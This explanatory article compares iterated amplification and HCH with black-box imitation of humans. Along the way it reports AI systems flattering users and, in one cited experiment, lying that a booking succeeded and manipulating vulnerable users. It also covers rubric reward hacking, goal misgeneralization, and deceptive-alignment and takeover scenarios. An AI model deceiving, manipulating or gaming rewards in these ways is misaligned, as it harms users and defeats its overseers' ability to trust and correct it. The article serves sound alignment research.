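# Iterated Amplification and HCH Compared with Black-Box Imitation of Humans

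## Tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge

Iterated amplification is a method for training an artificial intelligence (AI) to answer questions that are too hard for any one person to answer or check. A person splits a hard question into parts, passes the parts to copies of the current AI and combines the answers. Developers train the next version on the result, and the cycle repeats with the stronger version. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal that this cycle approaches, in which a person can consult perfect copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Both ideas come mainly from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed them in the 2010s as a way past the limits of a simpler and arguably safer method, training a neural network to copy what people do.

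### Where a training signal comes from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed in an example, and compare the network's output with a standard for what the output should have been. This comparison gives a single number, the loss, which is higher for worse outputs. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the outputs come to meet the standard. The developers' intentions affect training only through the standard they are able to supply.

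Researchers call that standard a training signal. In supervised learning, it is a right answer for each example, such as the label "cat" on a photograph. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward, a score for what the network did, and the network has to find out by trial which behaviour scores well. Developers use both to train chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained from a network that can already predict text. The network first learns from ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then writes its own responses, which the developers rate against several reward signals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in AI capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so the quality of such signals now matters a good deal.

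*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by the source of their training signal. Sometimes an algorithm can supply it, as when a short program determines who won a game of Go. More often a human has to, either by demonstrating the task (labelling an image, steering a robot by remote control) or by judging the machine's attempts. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond human scale". One person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the relevant material to judge how well a machine performs them.

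| | Algorithm | Human | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

In 2018 they knew of no general method for the right-hand column, the tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge. Developers have since extended the methods for the other two columns to more tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the rewards now in use, which include human feedback, automatic checks of answers in mathematics and coding, and rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a good response. A language model scores the response on each criterion separately, and the scores add up to a reward. Rubrics can be used where automatic checking fails, which is the vast majority of real-world tasks according to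 *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). But someone has to know which criteria to include, and the model has to be able to tell whether a response meets them.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) call a task crisp if experts can verify success and agree on it, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can say whether a picture contains a bus, for example, without being able to say how they know. The researchers call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement of them is also "systematically flawed". On these tasks, a person's approval is poor evidence that the answer is right.

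### Two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues discuss one such task, in which an AI must say which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Developers could train the AI on the judgements of human planners, but those judgements "may be very far from optimal". They could instead train it on how transit systems actually turned out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

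US transit projects support the low opinion of human judgement, at least for passenger numbers. The Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) compares forecasts with outcomes for systems that federal grants helped to build. The first ten projects attracted on average 42% of the riders their sponsors had forecast, and none exceeded 76%. Projects completed between 1990 and 2002 averaged 67%, and the next group, completed by 2007, averaged 75%. In the most recent group, which opened between 2007 and 2015, 48% of projects came within 20% of their predicted ridership, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023). Cost estimates had improved greatly by then, with about 86% of projects within 10% of the prediction.

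Some of the optimism in these forecasts may reflect the sponsors' interests more than an inability to predict, because the sponsors were applying for money and the agency used the forecasts to rate their applications. The forecasts also improved, partly because the agency kept collecting outcomes and applying the lessons. Those outcomes are a kind of training signal, but a very slow and sparse one. The four studies cover 81 projects that opened between 1983 and 2015, and sponsors now compare forecast and outcome two years after opening, following years of planning and construction. Anyone can count riders, but whether a city chose the right design also depends on what risks it should accept and how it should weigh one group's convenience against another's, which ridership counts don't measure.

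### When a proxy becomes the target

Developers who lack the signal they want usually substitute a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal. The danger is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society well enough while nobody is optimising it. But an AI trained by reinforcement learning to maximise satisfaction may score higher by keeping up false appearances, or by manipulating users into giving high ratings, than by serving them.

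Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Before release, offline evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and only some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The user trial also measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the new reward. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

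In experiments, training on user feedback has produced worse behavior, including deception and manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user wants to book a ticket, the booking tool fails out of the user's sight, and users tend to give the model a lower rating if it mentions the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like scenario, the researchers arranged for only 2% of users to reward encouragement of harmful wishes. The model learned to identify those users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Because the researchers set that percentage, the experiment is little evidence of how many such people exist, but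 it suggests that a small exploitable minority is enough for a model to learn to manipulate them.

Rubrics are harder to game than a thumbs-up, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that they are still proxies. One AI judge graded responses during training, and a panel of three stronger judges graded them again. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Even so, the responses became more complete but less accurate. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

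The full title of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* states a more optimistic conclusion, that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. Both results can hold, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas a network can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. The errors in the transit forecasts follow a pattern, since the average error went in the same direction in each of the first three studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to make this problem worse, because it leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

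### Copying people, or splitting the task

One response is to copy people directly instead of scoring the machine's attempts. Developers record what people do when they face a task and train a single network to reproduce it. The network is a black-box imitator if nobody reads its internal workings. This approach is appealing because the network is trained to resemble a person rather than to win approval, and its behaviour is roughly as familiar as ours. The transit case shows its limits, since a perfect copy of the people who planned those first ten projects would go on forecasting more than twice as many passengers as turn up.

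The other response is decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it. A person comparing two transit designs might ask separately about their usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost leads to one about construction, which can be answered by finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) breaks down the defence of a computer network in the same way, until one of the questions is whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. In the amplification step, copies of the current AI answer the subquestions, and the person decides how to combine the answers, including any value judgements. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the combined answer directly. According to Christiano and colleagues, the decomposition can be inefficient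 as long as it helps, because any improvement over a single copy's snap judgement gives the next model something to learn from.

Iterated amplification and HCH rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that people can do hard thinking as many small tasks, each solvable by someone who never sees the whole. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this for the hardest cases, because some of the small tasks will still require judgement on which experts disagree, and somebody has to combine uncertain answers whose errors may be related. They accept that decomposition is useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how far that holds for AI safety research. Industry practice hasn't settled the question either. Decomposition is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, and *Comprehension Audits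 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such methods in production.

### Safety, competitiveness and interpretability

Safety here depends on two questions, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether the training objective matches what the developers want, and inner alignment is about whether the trained network pursues that objective. A network can pursue a different objective even when the developers train for the right one. In the paper's example, a network learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn identical rewards in these mazes, so training does not favor one over the other. The difference appears only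 in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a real example from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network ran skilfully to the far right and missed the coin. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the result and found that when coins were scattered over the last fifth of each training level, the network learned to collect them anywhere. This remedy was easy to find because the researchers knew which two goals the training had failed to distinguish. Nobody has a list of the goals that training might fail to distinguish in a network that answers questions about economic policy.

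Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned these gaps into two questions for any training proposal. The outer question is whether we would like a model that was really trying to do what we trained it for. The inner question is how the training procedure can guarantee that we get such a model. For a black-box imitator, the outer question is whether we would be content with a faithful copy of the people in the data. For iterated amplification, it is whether we would be content with HCH. Both methods face the inner question because both end in a trained network.

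Hubinger also splits competitiveness in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI to do. Reinforcement learning in an elaborate simulated world might produce a very able system and still be too expensive to train. Both kinds of competitiveness affect safety, because a safe method that costs too much or delivers too little may go unused while competitors use a riskier one. Hubinger's extreme example is the proposal to do nothing, which would cause no catastrophe but would not prevent one either. A system somewhat behind the best could still be worth having if it were good enough to help with safety research.

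Interpretability, the extent to which people can understand how a system reaches its answers, has two easily confused senses. In the first, a person reads the steps of a process: the subquestions someone asked, the answers that came back, and the conclusion drawn from them. In iterated amplification, the written record of one such step is called a transcript. In the second, known as mechanistic interpretability, a person tries to work out what a network's weights compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the supervision of reasoning steps and mechanistic interpretability as separate approaches, and success at one does not ensure success at the other. Christiano and colleagues say that the procedure their trained network learns will generally not mirror the decomposition that produced its training data. An overseer might therefore have thousands of legible transcripts and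 a network as opaque as any network trained to imitate people.

Written steps also raise the question of faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. When Williams and colleagues gave their models a hidden scratchpad to reason in, they found some signs of deliberate strategy, but mostly arguments slanted to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

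## Copying people directly

Developers build a black-box imitator by behaviour cloning. They split recordings of people into pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it, then train a network to predict the action from the situation. The trained network is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for every possible action in any situation. To use it, developers feed in a new situation, carry out an action that the network predicts, and repeat with the situation that follows. Developers first train language models in much the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

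### How small errors add up

Supervised learning works best when a network's inputs in use resemble the ones it trained on. In behaviour cloning they may not, because the network's own actions affect its later inputs. If the person in the recordings always drove down the middle of the road, a network that drifts slightly to one side gets a view of the road that isn't in the recordings. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from the middle.

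Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters, it can make up to T²ε errors on average over a task of T steps. The bound is quadratic in T because the policy has T chances to err and a single error can spoil all the remaining steps.

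One cited example is a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which each builds on the last, so one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip cancels it. If the chance of a slip at each step is ε, the expected number of wrong outputs in T steps is (T + 1)/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε). With an error rate of one in a thousand, a sequence of 100 steps contains 4.7 wrong outputs on average, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the average to 17.7, nearly four times as many. Errors can even grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

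The usual remedy is to collect data on the states the learner itself reaches. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), introduced by Ross and colleagues, the policy acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and developers retrain the policy on all the data so far. Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. A controller trained only on a person's own laps kept falling off, however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The number of mistakes with DAgger grows in proportion to T, provided the demonstrator could recover from any one mistake within a few steps. If a single mistake is irreversible, the guarantee may be no better than before.

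Later theory is more favourable to plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their result assumes a common training loss, a network that could in principle reproduce the demonstrator exactly, and a total reward that stays within a fixed range however long the task is. But it measures success against the demonstrator's actual performance, including any slips. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied how to match the demonstrator without the slips. They found that once the demonstrator makes more than about one random slip per task, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the task's length. It grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the same fallible demonstrator what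 to do in the states the learner itself reaches. Few people complete a long task with only one slip, so the exponential case seems more relevant to copying them.

The remedy also works for language models that act over many steps. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used it to train two small models to fix software bugs. The models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, each almost four percentage points more than with the best alternative training method tested. Their demonstrator was a larger language model, which can label every step of every attempt automatically, whereas a human expert would have to do this by hand.

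### The case for the safety of imitators

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Since training pushes the network towards being indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how training would fail to achieve this.

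The conclusion does not rule out all harm. People commit fraud and start wars, and a good imitator might too. The second premise is also partly conjecture, because nobody has observed what a person does with total power.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. In three of them, the network settles on the wrong explanation of its data:

- David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so the network might learn to do the former. They reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world to make sure of X, and that a very capable network could tell the difference.
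- The essayist Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that treats its own recent outputs as the start of a story about an AI takeover, and continues the story. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the story would not contain a plan that works.
- Christiano raised the possibility that a predictor would come to suspect that intelligent beings elsewhere were broadcasting its data. It would then reproduce any errors they had planted to influence our world. They reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come straight from a world like ours.

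The remaining objections concern a goal-directed process inside the network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed two of them. The first is that good prediction requires choices about what to compute, and a process that makes those choices might seek control over people to predict them better. The second is that imitating human planning requires some ability to plan, which the network might use for its own goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a process would have no reason to consider its effects outside the computation, since it has never had any, and that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. The sixth objection, deceptive alignment, is adapted from Hubinger and colleagues' paper on learned optimization. A process with its own goal might imitate people during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursue that goal after release.

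The reply to Branwen is convincing for a faithful copy of a human author, but only because human authors are not capable enough to write a plan that works. If further training made the system better at planning than any author, the plan in its story might work. A system with access to email and bank accounts could also do considerable harm by following a plan that a human author could have written.

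Their answer to deceptive alignment is less secure. They argue that the hidden process would have almost nothing to do during training except approve the imitation computed by another part of the network, so training would tend to put the process's weights to better use. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment, and they are less confident in it than in their other arguments because it depends on the network's architecture. They also say that the process would have no reason to believe in a world that outlasts the current training step, because it never observes the network affecting anything. That holds for a network trained on fixed recordings, but it is more doubtful with a method like DAgger, where the network's earlier actions shape the situations it trains on.

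### When exact copying is impossible

The safety argument assumes that the system copies people well. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano points out that most realistic systems won't be able to copy people exactly at any rich task, because machines and people find different things difficult. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

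A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials. A robot that stacks the blocks in ten seconds never does, because the person never stacks them that slowly. So the best imitation by this measure is to fail every time. Christiano notes that other natural measures give the same answer, including how hard it is to tell the robot from the person. The developers want the robot to succeed slowly, but the person never demonstrates that.

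The promise that a copy "never does anything you wouldn't do" therefore fails, although this example is harmless and many bad copies would be useless rather than dangerous. Developers would not want the promise kept exactly anyway. When the robot can't copy a person perfectly, what it does depends on how its training scores different errors. Christiano's fallback is to have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and to train the system to maximise that score, which brings back the risk that the system will game the score instead of reproducing the behaviour.

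He looks for a compromise in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, in which the person makes the task easier to copy. The scheme is a game between a human called Hugh and two AIs called Arthur and Eva. Eva sees the outputs of Hugh and Arthur and guesses which of them produced each. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while always completing the task. With the blocks, Hugh would slow down to take ten seconds. Arthur could no longer win by failing, because Hugh never fails and Eva can recognise a failure.

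Only Hugh aims at any result in the world, so a carefully engineered catastrophe seems much less likely. However, Arthur can learn a task only if he and Hugh can both do it in ways that Eva cannot tell apart, and this may leave much less than either could do alone. In Christiano's example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can move without Eva telling them apart. Hugh also needs to understand what distinguishes him from Arthur, so Eva's judgements have to be comprehensible to him, and the game takes a lot of human labour.

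### The ceiling on ability

A perfect copy of a person can do what that person can do. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggested having the AI copy a person who already has help from other AIs, so that the standard rises as the helpers improve. This is close to the idea behind amplification.

Another, simpler reply is that developers can run many copies at once, each faster than a person thinks. A thousand copies at ten times human speed would do about 190 years of one person's work in a week. No single copy would be more capable than the original, but together they would already achieve more than one person could.

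Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that this misses how people keep learning over longer periods. He imagines a group of human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for a hundred years, who would emerge with entire new fields of science. He thinks language models would not, because people's brains keep changing as they learn, whereas an imitator's weights stay fixed once training ends. He grants that future models might reproduce about a minute of such a group's work.

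To show why, Byrnes describes a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million steps. An imitator that watched the whole process might learn to play as well as the program did by the end, but he does not expect it to keep improving as the program would. The program improves by adjusting its own weights millions of times, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of those adjustments without changing its own weights. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this.

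Commenters on the post objected that a model can write notes to itself that carry the results of a long computation into the next step, so its understanding could build up in the text while its weights stay the same. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which developers remove everything about linear algebra from a model's training data and then give it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicted that the model could not build on them, and that it would find its own notes as unintelligible as the books. Nobody has run the experiment. Another commenter argued that the limit comes from the standard architecture of language models rather than from imitation itself, which would make it easier to overcome.

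If Byrnes is right, extra speed and extra copies help with work that draws on existing knowledge, but much less with work that needs concepts nobody had at the start. Much valuable work draws on existing knowledge, though someone still has to decide how to divide it among the copies.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Developers of leading models now follow imitation with reinforcement learning. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive "base policy". The base policy is the network after it has learned to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for good results and a penalty, known as KL regularization, for straying too far from the base policy's probabilities. OpenAI describes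 training ChatGPT in the same order.

The penalty is meant to keep some of an imitator's safety while using the reward to gain ability. Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty cannot be relied on when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trustworthy person, which uses the data to weigh possible explanations of that person's behaviour. Real networks only approximate such a predictor, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to them.

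Developers also use imitation after reinforcement learning, but the student model copies another model instead of a human. Sriraman and colleagues count learning from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning among the chief successes of imitation for language models. Such a student copies a policy that was optimised for reward, so the fact that no human has ever taken over the world is little reassurance about the student.

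Cohen and Hutter do not extend their argument to such systems. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents trained for competence instead of human likeness, and they consider those agents a serious danger. Byrnes declined to say whether today's leading models get their abilities mainly from imitation. The main alternative to iterated amplification has therefore changed since Christiano proposed it, and is now a network that begins as an imitator and then trains on rewards. Such a network can surpass the people it learned from, but much of the reason for thinking a copy would be safe no longer applies to it.

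## HCH, a person who can consult copies of themselves

HCH extends Christiano's idea of copying a person who already has help by making the helpers copies of the same person. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he could consult the machine. Christiano considered this his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but iterated amplification aims at it, so it matters what HCH could do and whether we would want it.

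### The definition and its fixed points

Write H(Q, f) for the answer that a person H gives to a question Q when they can put further questions to some question-answerer f. The definition of HCH is then one line:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides of its definition. To find its answer to Q, we repeatedly replace the HCH on the right with that definition. This produces a tree. The person at the top reads Q and asks some subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a fresh copy of the person, who sees only that subquestion and can ask subquestions of their own.

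*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can divide up thinking, uses the example of 351 × 5,019. The person at the top might ask three copies for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, then add their answers (1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019) to get 1,761,669. In the ideal version the answers arrive instantly, because otherwise the whole tree of copies would have to finish within the time allowed to the person at the top.

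Readers of Christiano's post asked how the process ends. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and nobody does any work. The process ends if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into strictly simpler ones.

When some chains of questions never end, the definition may not specify a unique HCH. Any f for which f(Q) = H(Q, f) holds for every question is called a fixed point, and there can be many. If Hugh always forwards the question and repeats the reply, the condition becomes f(Q) = f(Q), so every f is a fixed point. One commenter suggested a worse case, a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into answering with the same text. If Hugh consults the machine about everything, a machine that always returns this text fits the definition as well as a sensible one. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique in such cases. He thought somebody would have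 to rule out a bad solution, and that we shouldn't count on a method to find the good one by itself.

A depth limit removes the ambiguity. We start with the person alone and build upwards:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q), with nobody to consult

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

Each level depends only on the one below, so each has exactly one answer, or one probability distribution over answers if the person is unpredictable. The brainwashing text can no longer appear in an answer just because it is self-consistent. Someone in the tree would have to write it, and it could then still pass to the levels above.

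Adding levels doesn't necessarily bring the answers closer to a final one. Suppose Hugh, asked a certain yes-or-no question, says yes when alone and otherwise says the opposite of the machine's answer. The answer then flips with each added level, and no fixed point exists. Few people would respond this way, but it is possible. Ought limits the tree differently, with a budget of calls. Each person decides how much of their budget a subquestion may use, and gets back whatever is left over.

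Christiano also defined versions that use a real algorithm in place of perfect copies. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. In another version, a reinforcement learner gives the answer that a human would rate most highly after consulting the same system. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. In 2016, Christiano guessed that the reinforcement learning version could probably match its algorithm's ability, but that the prediction version probably couldn't.

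### How much work fits in a tree

Suppose each person asks five questions and the tree extends ten levels below the top. The number of people is

1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = (5¹¹ − 1)/4 = 12,207,031

If each copy works for 15 minutes, the time limit in Ought's proposal, the copies do about 3.05 million hours of work in total, or roughly 1,500 working years of 2,000 hours each. Four-fifths of the copies are on the bottom level, where they answer without help.

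How long this takes depends on when people ask their questions. If everyone asks all five at once, the longest chain of work contains 11 people and takes two and three-quarter hours. If everyone waits for one answer before asking the next question, only one person works at a time and the tree takes the full 1,500 years. Many problems require at least some waiting, because people often don't know what to ask until they have heard the previous answer.

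One commenter asked Christiano what a bigger tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person could ask ten questions and think for a day. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or over four million working years. Christiano put it "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other references to material they hadn't read. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The tree certainly contains enough labour, but the commenter was among the less optimistic because each person starts as a beginner and one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

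### Messages, shared memory and bandwidth

What HCH can do depends on what people in the tree can pass to each other. In weak HCH, a person sends a copy a question, receives an answer, and never hears from that copy again. The question must therefore contain everything the copy needs, and the answer must contain everything it found out. As Ought points out, such a tree can't sort a list of a million items, because the list wouldn't fit in the question given to the first person.

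Strong HCH relaxes this in two ways. A person can send follow-up messages to a copy they have already consulted, and the copy remembers the conversation. Messages can also contain pointers, which stand for a piece of text or another copy without displaying it. Someone asked to summarise a book could read the first few sentences and pass on a pointer to the rest. Descriptions of strong HCH often include a shared memory that everyone can read and write. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary of Christiano's views by another writer with which Christiano had no major disagreements, considers how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. The writer expects that weak HCH would struggle and that strong HCH could perhaps manage, because knowledge could build up in the shared memory while individuals worked on it like ants in a colony. The writer admits that it is unclear how this would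 work in detail.

A drawback of follow-up messages is that the person at the top could keep talking to one assistant until it had done all the thinking, instead of splitting up the problem. This is harmless in the ideal version, where the assistant is another Hugh, but in a real system the assistant is an AI, possibly more capable than its overseer, and the overseer would have little left to manage.

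A separate choice is how much any one person may read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much material as they can. A low-bandwidth overseer may only see inputs from a fixed, finite set, and must pass anything larger to other copies without looking at it. Christiano had speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. The smaller set corresponds to about ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a coarse greyscale image, and the larger one to about 38 words.

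The limit is this drastic for security, because some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt the person who reads them, and a corrupted copy could then corrupt others. Nobody can check how a person would react to every possible page of text, but checking every input in a small set is more realistic.

Because the limit leaves a finite set of inputs, developers could write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. So if a tree of lookup tables couldn't do some task, a tree of low-bandwidth overseers couldn't either. These overseers can't use much of what people know but can't explain. A translator who sees a whole sentence can draw on a feel for both languages, which is lost when each copy sees only a couple of words. Saunders concludes that the AI would no longer learn to reason from humans, and that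 people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly so the AI could learn from that.

Christiano was more hopeful that such explicit reasoning could replace intuition. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows and support their claims with ever simpler ones, until the judge looks at a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested that a tree could classify images by following the same steps in reverse. Three rounds are not much evidence, and pictures of cats may be easier to break into simpler parts than a difficult translation. Much of HCH's intuitive appeal comes from imagining high-bandwidth overseers, but Saunders understood Christiano to think the low-bandwidth version was more likely to work.

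### Problems a tree could solve in principle

Complexity classes group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, can double with each extra symbol. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) uses these classes to compare training methods, and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020), strengthens several of the results.

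| Training target | Class reached | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| One person, copied directly | P | Problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate between two AIs before a human judge | PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Problems that some program can always settle in the end |

Hubinger generously assumes that the person can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, and gets instant answers from a model with unlimited computing power. A method "accesses" a class if the person has a strategy under which any model trained to the lowest possible loss answers every problem in the class correctly. The person need not be able to check those answers. The results are lower bounds, so a method might access harder classes than the table shows.

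In the proofs, people simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. In the original proof for weak HCH, which reached only PSPACE, each person receives a description of the whole tape, works out one step, and asks the next copy what happens from there. This works as long as the tape is short enough for a person to read, but a program that runs for exponential time can fill an exponentially long tape.

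The follow-up avoids this problem by never writing the tape down. People ask what state the machine was in at step i, or which symbol was a given number of places from its position at that step. A person can answer by asking two or three such questions about the previous step, and the questions stay short because a number as large as 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits to write. The person at the top asks about a step by which the program must have finished. Strong HCH doesn't need this method, because pointers let a person carry out one step on a tape of any length without reading the rest.

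These trees are enormous. At one step per level, a tree with ten levels can follow a program for about ten steps, but an exponential-time program may need more steps than there are atoms on Earth. Real people don't match the assumption either. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that multiplying a trillion numbers together is a problem in P, but no person could do it.

Another commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, so any model that developers train will fall short of the ideal one. Arguments that the ideal model is safe therefore don't establish that the real one is. Hubinger broadly agreed and concluded that developers need guarantees that still hold when a model falls short of the optimum.

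Comparing HCH with direct imitation is still informative because both start from the same person. If that person can solve only problems in P, a perfect copy has the same limit, while the person consulting copies can in principle solve much harder problems. But the people in the proofs follow an existing program. The proofs don't show how to split a problem when no program for it exists, and whether people can do this has to be tested by experiment.

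### One person thinking for a long time

Supporters often picture HCH as a person with an enormous amount of time to think. For example, a house buyer with enough time could look at every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and compare them for safety, price and things to do. A buyer with many clones could get much the same result by having one clone study each feature of each neighbourhood, others combine the findings, and the rest compare neighbourhoods in pairs until only one neighbourhood was left.

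A tree can also imitate continuous thought through notes. Someone makes a little progress, writes it down, and gives the problem and the notes to a copy, who does the same. The FAQ uses this to argue that slow thinkers could eventually match brilliant ones. It supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, multiplies the time needed by 100. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion.

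A tree could supply two billion years of labour with only 19 levels below the top, if each person asks five questions and works for 15 minutes. Ten levels would supply only 1,500 years, but each further level has five times as many people as the one above. The ratio of 100 is the doubtful step, because it assumes that a slower person could eventually reach every insight of a cleverer one through a chain of smaller insights. If some ideas can't be broken up in this way, more years of labour won't be enough to reach them.

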